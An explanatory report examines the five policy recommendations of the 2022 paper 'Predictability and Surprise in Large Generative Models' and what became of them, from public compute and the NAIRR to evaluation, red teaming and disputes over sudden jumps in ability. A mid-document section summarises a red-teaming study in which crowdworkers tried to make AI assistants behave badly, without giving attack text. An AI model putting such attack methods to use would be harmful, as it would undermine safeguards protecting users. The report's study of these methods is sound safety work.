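# The policy recommendations of "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models": compute access, model evaluation and governance

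## The 2022 paper and its five recommendations

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), discusses why the abilities of large AI models are hard to predict and what governments, companies and researchers might do about it. Its thirty authors worked at the AI company Anthropic. They released it as a preprint on 15 February 2022, and it appeared that June at FAccT, an annual academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It closes with five recommendations, which range from public computing power for universities to new kinds of company oversight.

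The paper uses "large generative model" to mean a model that learns from a very broad body of data and then produces text, images or code. The standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which engineers measure either in arithmetic operations or in the cost of the chips. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and in early 2022 private companies built nearly all of them.

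Anthropic intended to be one of those companies. In May 2021 it announced its first funding round, $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems, and listed GPT-3 among its team's earlier projects (Anthropic, 2021). Jack Clark, a co-founder who had also worked at OpenAI, drafted the paper's arguments about incentives and policy. Deep Ganguli ran most of the experiments, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, advised on the framing. When Anthropic announced its next round, of $580 million, it had about 40 staff and cited the paper's analysis as proof that safety research has to happen "at scale", on large and expensive models.

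The authors had a stake in these recommendations. Their employer, Anthropic, would be subject to any rules that followed, and it raised money partly by arguing that safety research needs large models. That does not make the argument wrong, and at least one recommendation, to build up universities as a counterweight to industry, does not obviously benefit Anthropic. Still, the conflict of interest is a reason to notice which remedies the paper left out.

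### Smooth averages, sudden abilities

The thesis starts from a regularity. A language model trains by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how far its predictions miss. When developers increase parameters, data and compute together, the loss falls along a curve of roughly this form:

loss ≈ k × C^(−α)

C is the compute, and k and α are constants that developers fit to past training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. A scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind for compute, data or model size. By 2022, the line had held over several orders of magnitude, as long as compute, data and model size were all sufficient. Extra parameters are wasted, for example, if there is too little data.

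Performance on a single task can show an abrupt jump, a sudden rise as models grow after little or no progress at smaller sizes. The paper's clearest example is three-digit addition. GPT-3-type models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Average error fell smoothly across the same range of sizes, with no sign that the largest model would be able to add.

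How can both be true of the same models? Ganguli and colleagues answer that any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model might produce, so it can change fast while the whole barely moves. They compare it to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. The comparison explains why jumps are compatible with scaling laws. It offers no help in guessing which task will jump next, and the authors admit that they do not know when or why jumps happen. (Later researchers questioned whether some of the jumps were real.)

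Even if someone could forecast every jump, these models could still surprise people, because users can type anything into them and an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" demonstrates this with a task that it says no language model should perform, predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Each model received 50 examples with known outcomes, taken from Broward County, Florida, records, and then a description of a new defendant. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a proprietary risk score for the same defendants.

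The model was also biased in the same way as COMPAS. When the description included race, its false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The model raised fewer false alarms than COMPAS for both groups, and the authors warn that the dataset contains errors. These caveats don't change their main point, that general training had produced a working, biased predictor of crime that nobody had set out to build. Outputs were also hard to control. In a separate test, larger models generated steadily more toxic text.

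### Why the authors expected deployment anyway

Predictable returns attract investment. A scaling law lets a developer estimate in advance the cost of reaching a given loss, and if performance on a valuable task improves steadily as the loss falls, the developer can estimate the return too.

One of the paper's experiments illustrates this calculation. Models of increasing size predicted how people would rate films. Prediction error fell steadily, to 0.94 for the largest model, slightly better than the 0.98 from guessing each film's average rating. The best specialised system scored 0.82. If the trend continued, a language model would need about 800 trillion parameters to match it, more than four thousand times the size of GPT-3. A sensible company would not build such a model, and could decide that before spending any money. For a different task, the same calculation might favour building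 one. The paper adds that scientific curiosity and prestige, like profit, encourage developers to build large models.

The first of three obstacles was cost. Training GPT-3 took several million dollars and specialist engineers, whereas a decade earlier a graduate student had trained AlexNet, a leading image-recognition model of its day, on one desktop computer for a few thousand dollars. The second was safety, because developers had no robust way to stop a model from producing sexist remarks or inventing facts. The third was the lack of agreed standards for releasing such a system, which left each company to make up its own. The paper describes the situation as "building the plane as it is taking off".

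Despite this, well-funded developers in the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and Britain disclosed nine more language models comparable in size to GPT-3 between its announcement in May 2020 and January 2022. Universities had fallen far behind. The largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were ten to a hundred times smaller than the industry's, and outsiders usually had to study the larger models through an interface that a company controlled and charged for.

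Ganguli and colleagues conclude from this that companies will keep building and deploying large generative models despite the potential for harm. In their policy section, they take that as given and look for ways to steer development and deployment. Someone who thought governments could halt deployment, or should try, would have written a different list.

### The five recommendations

The paper's order is as follows.

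1. Reduce the gap in compute between companies and universities. This one is mainly for governments, which could set up "national research clouds" offering academics free or heavily subsidised computing. Universities and public bodies would also have to find the money to keep engineers who might otherwise leave for industry. The reasoning is that people who lack the means to build large models are badly placed to study what is wrong with them.

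2. Improve knowledge of red teaming, which means deliberately probing a model for harmful behaviour so that its developer can correct it before release. Here the job falls to developers. The authors want them to run internal red teams, publish their methods and data, and consider prizes for outsiders who find repeatable ways to break a system.

3. Explore new governance structures and government interventions. Developers and governments share this task. A company might submit to an outside body that can censure it in public, or seat board members who represent civil society or academia. Governments should fund the monitoring of deployed systems and help an auditing profession to grow. The authors expect a mixture of soft regulation, their term for voluntary best practices, and hard regulation, in which those practices become binding standards and laws.

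4. Improve the tools for evaluation. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Research funders should support the people who build such tests, and companies and independent research groups should invest as well. The authors particularly want tools that search for unknown abilities, since a fixed set of questions only measures the known ones.

5. Improve understanding of abrupt jumps. This is work for researchers, though the authors name no institution to do it or pay for it. Their own impression was that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. They propose a systematic count, a search for early warning signs, and the use of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model.

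"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" covers cooperation on norms within its governance recommendation, not as a separate one. The recommendation is for developers to agree on best practices, seek comment from a wider group, and perhaps create third-party organisations to write standards. It is also the most tentative of the five. It opens with the claim that new governance "may be prudent" if models keep growing in ability and cost, whereas the request for academic compute includes named precedents and a price comparison.

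Anthropic's September 2022 memo for policymakers, also titled *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, is a shorter version of the paper. It keeps the five recommendations but omits the advice on how to carry them out, and it changes their order. Compute stays first, evaluation moves from fourth to second, and the study of jumps is third. Red teaming drops to fourth and governance to fifth.

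The memo gives no reason for the change, and its bullet points may not be ranked. Still, the new order fits what the company was asking Congress for. Clark (2022), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, made three recommendations to the Senate commerce committee on 29 September, none of which covered how AI companies should govern themselves. They were to measure AI progress, build experimental computing infrastructure for academic and government users, and pay for testing tools.

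Neither version of the paper proposes a licence for training or releasing a model, a compute threshold above which special rules would apply, or a pause in development, though such measures later became familiar. In July 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) urged the US government to set thresholds for frontier models, track the data centres able to produce them, and require checks on customers who use large amounts of compute. The milder 2022 list suited a company that planned to train such models. It also follows from the paper's premise that deployment would continue in any case, and the record does not show which of these reasons mattered more.

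### Earlier sources and later influence

The recommendations contained little that was new. The authors acknowledge that other researchers had already made the individual points about scaling and open-endedness, and claim only to have combined them. They took red teaming from computer security, and they name several open-source evaluation tools that already existed.

The recommendation on compute draws most clearly on earlier work, since it backs a proposal that was already under way. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme to give researchers and educators shared access to compute, data, models and training. It was still a plan in 2022. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), a white paper by Ho, King, Wald and Wan at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), traces the idea to a call by the institute's directors in late 2019. Congress authorised a task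 force on 1 January 2021, and the White House announced its launch on 10 June in *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021), eight months before the preprint. Ganguli and colleagues cite both the task force and the white paper.

This makes the paper's influence hard to establish. If a government later adopts one of the recommendations, the paper or Anthropic's lobbying may have helped, or the idea may already have been circulating. This report therefore separates three grades of evidence: citation, advocacy and resemblance.

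The strongest evidence of the paper's influence is a citation in a policy document, which shows that the drafters at least knew the work and found it useful, though they may have taken only a small point from it. Citations by the paper's own authors do not count. This excludes Clark's Senate testimony, which cites the paper in a footnote to support the claim that models turn out to have capabilities their developers did not anticipate.

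Clark's testimony counts as advocacy, meaning that the authors or their employer pressed the same proposal elsewhere. After the footnote, Clark endorsed the NAIRR and asked for a larger role in AI testing for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. In later testimony to the House science committee, he noted that Anthropic had endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR in law, and had joined the programme's pilot as one of 25 non-governmental partners. The company also wanted $15 million for NIST's work on AI measurement and standards, according to VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*. Lawmakers could have learned of the ideas through this advocacy, but it does not prove that they acted on them. Stanford and 22 university computer science departments had also been campaigning for the NAIRR for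 some time before Anthropic joined them.

Resemblance is the weakest evidence of the paper's influence, and the easiest to mistake for something stronger. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, contains nearly the same thesis as the Anthropic paper: average performance improves fairly predictably with scale, while specific new capabilities are much harder to predict. But the footnotes to its passage on sudden capabilities cite a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues on emergent abilities and a 2023 reply by Schaeffer and colleagues. By then the thesis was widely shared among people who studied scaling, so a civil servant could have learned it without reading the Anthropic paper.

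## Computing power for academic researchers

The case for giving universities more compute starts from a graph by Ganguli and colleagues, which shows how much compute went into major AI systems from about 1960 onwards and whether each came from a company or a university. The largest recent experiments used more than 300,000 times as much compute as those of a decade earlier, a doubling every six or seven months. Over the same period, universities' share of large results fell sharply. Clark told the Senate in September 2022 that universities ran most of the largest experiments from the 1960s until 2010, but that by then companies ran the vast majority.

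Danny Hernandez, one of the paper's authors, did the counting, using compute estimates from *AI and Compute*, a 2018 study that Hernandez and Amodei published through OpenAI, with additions from newer work by Sevilla and colleagues. Hernandez classified each training run mainly by its first author's employer. First authors with posts at both a university and a company counted as industry, because people with access to both institutions' machines usually prefer the company's. The falling line on the graph is a LOWESS fit, a curve that follows the local average of scattered points.

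The appendix warns of sampling bias because the data lack compute estimates for the models that companies use in search, recommendation engines and self-driving cars. Leaving out these industrial models probably overstates the academic share. The rule on dual affiliations understates it by crediting some partly academic work to companies. Neither seems likely to explain a fall this steep, though the exact percentages are not very reliable.

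### The case for public compute

A gap in spending does not by itself justify public funding, so the paper's argument also relies on other claims. Outsiders cannot build large models, and small ones are a poor substitute because many of the most surprising abilities appear only at large scale. Academics and government scientists are worth equipping because they are more likely to seek knowledge than profit and can draw on more varied expertise than a company can.

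In early 2022, a training run for a frontier model cost roughly $1 million to $10 million. By comparison, the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost $5 billion to build, and the planners of the ITER fusion reactor expected to spend $10 billion to $15 billion. Ganguli and colleagues wanted governments, which already buy expensive shared instruments for scientists, to fund computing power for academic researchers and the staff to run it. They pointed to Compute Canada, which already served academics, and to BigScience, a research project training large models on a supercomputer that the French government partly subsidised.

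The argument combines two different needs, building a model and running one. GovAI's *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford sent to the NAIRR task force in June 2022, distinguishes between them. In it, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung accepted that there was a compute divide and noted that every system to set a new record for training compute since 2016 had come from a private lab. But much useful research needs only access to a model that someone else has trained.

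Heim and Anderljung gave the example of a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. They guessed that it had taken fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens (word fragments) each, with a short reply to each prompt. That came to about $24 at OpenAI's prices. They therefore wanted the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to run a platform where academics could use their compute allowance to query large models, and to find ways of persuading companies to take part.

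Clark told the House science committee on 6 February 2024 that access provided by companies was necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic was already giving some outside researchers free or subsidised use of its models, but every query cost it money, which other companies might not choose to spend. Its staff also had to spend time teaching researchers how to get good results. Someone had to select the projects as well. Anthropic mostly chose safety research, and Clark did not know whether that was the best use of its models.

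Selection seems the most serious of these problems because a company that picks its own examiners can avoid the awkward ones, though Clark did not give this reason. Cost matters too, even for a rich university. McKenzie (2024), in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*, reports from the same hearing that an AI institute at Georgia Tech had a budget of $1,000 a month for ChatGPT, and that one researcher used it up in a day by switching to a more advanced version.

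### Cloud companies and new risks

Before the paper appeared, the AI Now Institute, writing with the Data & Society Research Institute, raised a different objection in a 2021 submission, *Democratize AI?* They argued that the NAIRR would strengthen the large technology companies it was supposed to counterbalance, because licensing those companies' infrastructure was the only plausible way to supply it in the short to medium term. They also cited evidence that large AI systems discriminate and damage the climate, and wanted the project paused until the task force had settled how to protect the privacy of government data. They objected to the talk of a "tech cold war" surrounding the project as well.

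Ganguli and colleagues cite this submission in a footnote, where they acknowledge the issue but do not resolve it. They say that they do not distinguish between public and private infrastructure, and that governments will have to examine the long-term effects of empowering particular providers.

The pilot version of the NAIRR partly answered the concern about dependence on cloud companies. The six computing resources that McKenzie lists at its launch all belonged to national laboratories or academic supercomputing centres, so licensing from cloud companies was not the only way to begin. However, Albergotti (2024) reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* that Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that pledged resources, and a much larger system might have had to rely on them more heavily. The two institutes were right that supporters would invoke competition with China.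 At the February 2024 hearing, a Republican subcommittee chairman argued for AI research infrastructure by warning of the Chinese Communist Party's industrial policy, and Clark's Senate testimony had included a long comparison with China.

Another footnote in the paper acknowledges that public compute could make AI more dangerous, because more organisations with serious computing power means more developers who must coordinate on safety. The paper considers the added risk small, since the number of companies was growing anyway and academics have less reason to deploy a model commercially. This overlooks the fact that academics like to share their work, and that a university can enable misuse by posting a capable model online, without selling anything.

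To address this, GovAI proposed stricter review for projects that received more compute. Researchers on a small project might sign a code of conduct and face spot checks, while a very large project might need an outside audit or a red-team exercise before release. Heim and Anderljung cited the Anthropic paper in support, arguing that nobody can predict what a large general model will be able to do. The citation is independent, but it appears in advice to a government task force, not in the task force's own plan.

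### Anthropic's $4 billion request

Anthropic answered the same consultation on 29 June 2022, four months after the preprint. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) published its reply as one of 23 in *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations*. In the reply, Anthropic reprinted the graph of industry and academic compute, citing the paper, and asked for far more than the paper did.

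Anthropic thought a competitive NAIRR would have about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train most large models, and would cost roughly $4 billion over three years. About 30% of the capacity would go to a few attempts to build models on an industrial scale, after a stricter review of their possible effects on society. The rest would go to a broad range of academics. The company wanted to start with a smaller version that could run at least one experiment on more than 100 chips at once.

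Canada's experience supported the request for scale, since its national programme could grant researchers only 24% of the GPUs they applied for in 2022. But in its reply Anthropic also quoted GovAI's finding that the GPT-3 bias study had needed less than $100 of compute, and observed that at such prices the NAIRR could support thousands of researchers. Anthropic was therefore arguing for both a few enormous projects and a great many tiny ones, which require quite different machines.

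Clark's Senate testimony that September set a more limited goal. Industry would probably go on defining the frontier, and universities needed to work close enough to it to check the safety of the leading systems. Clark added that running a public facility would force officials to decide openly which large experiments to allow, a decision that companies made in private. (A footnote discloses that an Anthropic language model wrote most of the conclusion, including its praise for the NAIRR.)

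In February 2024, Clark gave the House committee cost estimates drawn from Anthropic's own work and published research. He estimated that a large AI system cost $10,000 to $100,000 before 2020, which an ordinary grant could cover. A frontier model cost $1 million to $5 million in 2020, $10 million to $20 million in 2021 and 2022, and $50 million to $100 million by 2022 and 2023. Clark wanted public infrastructure to match or nearly match industry's, and said the NAIRR should reserve part of its capacity for a few "big-ticket projects" each year, chosen by a consortium.

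Academics' need for computing power became more urgent as companies began to keep their methods to themselves. Academics had long been able to learn from industry's published papers even when they could not repeat the experiments. Albergotti reports that leading AI companies were telling some staff to stop publishing, and that Anthropic itself held back its findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Ganguli told Albergotti that the next big breakthroughs would probably come from researchers outside the private sector if they had enough compute and data.

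### From task force to operations center

The US government adopted the idea on a smaller scale. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, published in January 2023, recommended a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. According to the passage quoted by HPCwire, $2.25 billion of this would go to "resource providers", the organisations supplying computing and other resources. New providers would join every two years, at $750 million each time, and each would last six years. The full budget came to about $433 million a year, a third of what Anthropic had proposed.

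The pilot opened in January 2024, funded by existing agency budgets and donations, after an executive order gave NSF 90 days to launch it. One of its main machines, the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had been due to close at the end of 2023, but the Department of Energy kept it running for some months without extra funding. An NSF official told the House committee that the main signs of success would be the number of underserved researchers reached and the variety of their projects. Those are reasonable aims for a science programme, but a programme could meet them without bringing any researcher closer to the computing power used for frontier models.

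An NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still operating after Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects. Neither total shows how much compute a typical project received, which is the figure that matters for the 2022 paper's argument.

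In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service. Its new operations center, run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, will build a single portal, train and support users, and coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply machines. The award pays for this work but not for a new supercomputer. A separate NSF program, announced on 4 August, puts $100 million into state and regional hubs that will work with local governments, universities, companies and charities to widen access to compute and data.

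Congress has not yet written the NAIRR into law. Supporters of the CREATE AI Act hoped to pass it in 2024 but had to reintroduce it in March 2025. The House science committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who feared that rising costs would leave advanced research to large companies "behind closed doors". His argument is close to the paper's, but it was widely shared by 2026, so the similarity does not show that the paper influenced him. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action on the House bill as of 2 September 2026.

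The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), is far removed from the original idea of a giant public cluster. It defines the NAIRR's function as connecting researchers and educators with resources that agencies, states and private bodies provide. It requires a free tier of access and lets the programme charge fees for the rest. It specifies no funding amount, so passing it would make the NAIRR more permanent but not larger.

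Britain committed money sooner than the United States. Clark told the House committee that the British government had pledged £300 million, or about $380 million, to its own national AI research resource in late 2023. That is nearly eleven times the operations center's award, though Britain has only about a fifth of the US population. However, the two sums pay for different things, and the American figure excludes the public supercomputers that the NAIRR borrows.

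### The price of keeping up

The operations center's award comes to $7 million a year. The table compares this amount and the collider's $5 billion cost with Clark's estimates for a single frontier training run. The last two rows are estimates for future runs, which Clark offered in February 2024 as possibilities, not predictions.

| Period | Cost of one frontier run | Runs for the price of the collider | Years of the center's budget per run |
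|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1–5 million | 1,000–5,000 | under 1 |
| 2021–22 | $10–20 million | 250–500 | 1.4–3 |
| 2022–23 | $50–100 million | 50–100 | 7–14 |
| 2024–25 (forecast) | hundreds of millions | 25 or fewer | 29 or more |
| Late 2025 onwards (forecast) | $1 billion | 5 | about 143 |

The center's annual budget would not have covered one frontier training run in 2022, even if the center could spend it all on chips. At $1 billion a run, the full five-year award would cover 3.5% of one. The task force's plan is a fairer comparison. It left about $350 million over six years for costs other than paying the resource providers, including the body that would run the NAIRR. That is roughly $58 million a year, eight times what the center receives.

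The comparison with the collider has become less apt over time, and it was uneven from the start because Ganguli and colleagues compared the price of one experiment with that of a whole laboratory. A computing cluster is more comparable to a laboratory, and Anthropic estimated that a competitive cluster would cost $4 billion over three years, not far below the collider's construction cost. The collider has also served physicists since 2008, whereas the task force expected to retire its computing systems after six years.

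Particle physicists also have the advantage that no company is building a bigger collider. In early 2024 Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. Clark estimated that, at about $30,000 each, they represented $10.5 billion, more than twice the cost of the collider. The collider is still a precedent for spending billions on a shared scientific instrument, but the comparison no longer supports the paper's suggestion that keeping academics near the frontier would be cheap.

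### What open-weight models change

Academics have gained most from open-weight models, which the recommendation did not ask for. In early 2022 the largest freely downloadable language model was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, from the research group EleutherAI. Clark told the Senate that by that September the best open model was GLM-130B, from a group linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing. By late 2026 the largest open-weight models had a trillion parameters or more, at least fifty times as many as GPT-NeoX.

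In 2022, Heim and Anderljung of GovAI predicted that companies would grow more reluctant to let people download large models, and that outsiders would use them mainly through company interfaces. This is true of the most capable models, but many others that are good enough to be worth studying can be downloaded. Researchers who have a model's weights can retrain it for a new purpose or examine its internal computations, and no company can withdraw their access halfway through a project.

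Running such a model still takes money. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters fill a terabyte of memory, which is more than twelve H100 chips can hold. Thirteen chips would cost about $390,000 at Clark's price, excluding electricity and engineers' pay. Few departments could buy them for one project, but a national programme could easily share them among many projects. Clark suggested in 2024 that the NAIRR should host open models for this purpose, and this role fits its budget better than any other proposed for it.

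Some research requires training new models, so downloading existing ones does not help. To learn how a change in the training data affects a model's behaviour, researchers must train the model at least twice. To find out why an ability appears suddenly, they need a series of models of different sizes, trained in the same way, and the largest must be big enough for the ability to appear.

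## Testing models and explaining sudden gains in ability

Access to computing power is of little use to researchers who don't know what to look for. Three of the paper's recommendations address this: building better evaluation tools, improving red teaming and studying abrupt jumps in ability.

### Fixed tests and searching tests

An evaluation can search for abilities that nobody has listed by varying the prompts or tasks instead of using a fixed set of questions. Ganguli and colleagues wanted tools that do this, as well as tools that run a very broad range of tests. Their own experiment on predicting crime shows why such tools are needed, since no standard test of a language model would have included that task.

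The paper's examples don't quite match the tools it asks for. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is open-source software that runs a model through many existing tests, and BIG-bench is a huge collection of tasks from outside contributors. Both are broad, but neither searches for unknown abilities. The paper also doesn't suggest how much research funders or companies should spend on such tools.

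Anthropic soon found that even fixed tests were hard to run. Its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), which Ganguli and Clark wrote with two colleagues, describes an attempt to use BIG-bench, which by then contained 204 evaluations from more than 450 authors. Anthropic gave up on it after engineers struggled to install it and found that it ran slowly and that some of its tests contained bugs.

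Simpler tests had problems too. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and a small formatting change, such as putting the answer letters in square brackets, could shift a model's accuracy by about 5%. Some of its questions had wrong answers or none, and models might have seen others during training. On a test of social bias, some of Anthropic's models got a perfect score of zero because they weren't answering the questions. This was discovered after one of the test's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering at all.

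Anthropic had more success having models write new tests, which took minutes instead of days or months. This is closer to the searching tools the paper recommended, though people still had to check the questions, and a model may pass on its own biases to the tests. The company advised governments to fund one good evaluation rather than ten weaker ones, and to pay engineers to make existing tests easier to run.

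Two years later, Ganguli co-wrote a broader criticism, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, with Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025). They judged the existing system of evaluation insufficient, partly because widely used fixed tests may not measure what they are supposed to measure.

### The red-teaming study

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" recommended internal red teams, published methods and prizes for outsiders ("bug bounties"). It also recommended fixed sets of difficult inputs, people who would probe a model over several turns of conversation, and a plan for correcting any problems found. Outside firms might sell red teaming as a service once researchers understood it better, and developers could use automated methods alongside human testers.

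The authors followed their own advice within months. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 American crowdworkers to hold conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. The assistant ran on models of three sizes, with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types:

- a plain language model
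- the same model with written examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a model that drafted 16 replies and kept the two that a scoring model rated least harmful
- a model trained through reinforcement learning to earn good ratings from the scoring model

The workers did not know which model they had. They produced 38,961 attempts, and Anthropic released the records.

The main finding was that the reinforcement-learning models became harder to red team as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. The models that chose among 16 drafts were the hardest to red team at every size, though often because they gave evasive answers.

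This finding is weaker than it sounds because it depends on ratings from the scoring model. The reinforcement-learning models were trained to get high ratings from that model, so their good scores partly reflect the training. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Agreement on what counted as success was also low. When reviewers re-rated 1,000 conversations, their agreement with the original workers was 0.32 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

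Still, the study found that larger plain models did no worse than small ones when people attacked them, which a fixed test had missed. It describes this result as surprising, as the earlier paper had found that larger models produced more toxic text. The study also reports large gaps in its coverage. About 50 people made some 80% of the attempts, and nobody tested the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python.

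Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* reports hundreds of thousands of downloads of one of its red-teaming datasets, a sign that other developers wanted the data. But the 2022 study warned that most organisations have strong reasons to keep such results private, because they can be offensive, embarrassing or sensitive. This is a serious problem for a recommendation that relies on companies volunteering their findings. The study called for shared norms on how to red team and what to publish.

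Some developers now routinely automate red teaming. OpenAI reports that before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest internal attackers. Expert testing for national security is harder to standardise, and in 2023 Anthropic called red teaming "more art than science". Some testers needed security clearances, which limited what they could tell the developer about the faults they had found.

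### Are the jumps real?

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" asked how often abrupt jumps occur, whether they are more common in certain kinds of task, why they happen, and whether any signs precede them. Besides three-digit addition, it gave two examples. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU at sizes below 6 billion parameters, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Google's code-writing models improved little as their size grew a hundredfold, and then the share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size.

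*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave sudden gains in ability their usual name. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by simply extrapolating from the smaller models.

The best-known objection came a year later from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They quote the Anthropic paper as an example of the view they dispute, and argue that many jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a completely correct answer is then p⁵. The table shows five imaginary models, each a little better than the last.

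| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The first and last columns change in equal steps. The middle column stays close to zero and then rises sharply, even though the models have not changed suddenly. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true success rate of 0.03% will usually score zero on 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits are not really independent, but GPT-3's arithmetic roughly followed this pattern. Progress was smooth when they counted wrong digits, and even the small models beat chance when they used more questions.

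They also examined the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-bench. More than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The jumps disappeared for Google's LaMDA models under a rule that used the probability assigned to each option.

The "mirage" argument explains many jumps well, but it is less reassuring than its name suggests. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with four correct digits out of five, so the model still becomes useful suddenly. A model would also suddenly become able to do a dangerous task that fails if any step fails. But developers can get an early warning by tracking the probability of each correct digit, which can show progress before the model gets any whole answer right.

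Some jumps also seem to remain when the scoring rule changes. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps but that others persist. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it.

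The most useful count of how often jumps occur comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance sometimes fell with scale, sometimes rose and then fell, and sometimes was noisy or showed no trend, so these tasks can't all be counted as jumps. *Predictability and Surprise* may well be right to suggest that jumps affect a minority of tasks, but unpredictability in general is much more common. Whether a task scales predictably also depends on the experiment. One test of common sense gave a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in another, after changes as minor as the number of answer options.

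### Forecasts before and during training

Researchers have since become better at predicting scores on particular tasks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) extends the usual formula, which is based on training compute, to include the amount of text supplied with a question. The formula was fitted to versions of Meta's Llama 2 and held for other models across three orders of magnitude of compute.

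*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network, which learns from the training records of public models how accuracy tends to develop and then predicts how a new model's accuracy will continue. Its average error was 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. The method needs results from earlier in the new model's training, so it can't help a developer who hasn't started training. A method with a low average error can also be badly wrong on the one task that matters for safety.

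*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) gives some support to the 2022 paper's hope that mechanistic interpretability could provide warning signs. An early signal inside a language model predicted when induction heads would form. These are small mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. To measure false alarms, the experiment included training runs that could not develop the ability. But induction heads are simple and well understood, and nobody has a comparable signal for an ability such as planning a cyberattack.

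Outsiders often lack even the numbers that a forecast requires. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined 62 systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. Compute has also become a poorer guide to performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that work done after the main training run often brings out latent abilities, so models with similar compute can perform very differently.

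### NIST and the testing institutes

In April 2023, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* turned the case for evaluation into a budget request. It asked Congress to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) $15 million more for AI than in the previous year and 22 more posts, which would roughly double its AI staff. NIST had already requested $5 million of that increase and about 11 of the posts, so Anthropic was adding about $10 million and 11 posts. The request was far smaller than the $4 billion Anthropic had wanted for academic computing.

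The money would help NIST check whether existing evaluations were valid, design new ones and build a voluntary testbed for language models. The precedent was NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, which compares commercial systems. That October, Anthropic proposed a similar public "AI safety leaderboard" and pointed out that the NIST test had exposed higher error rates for women and people of colour and put pressure on vendors to improve.

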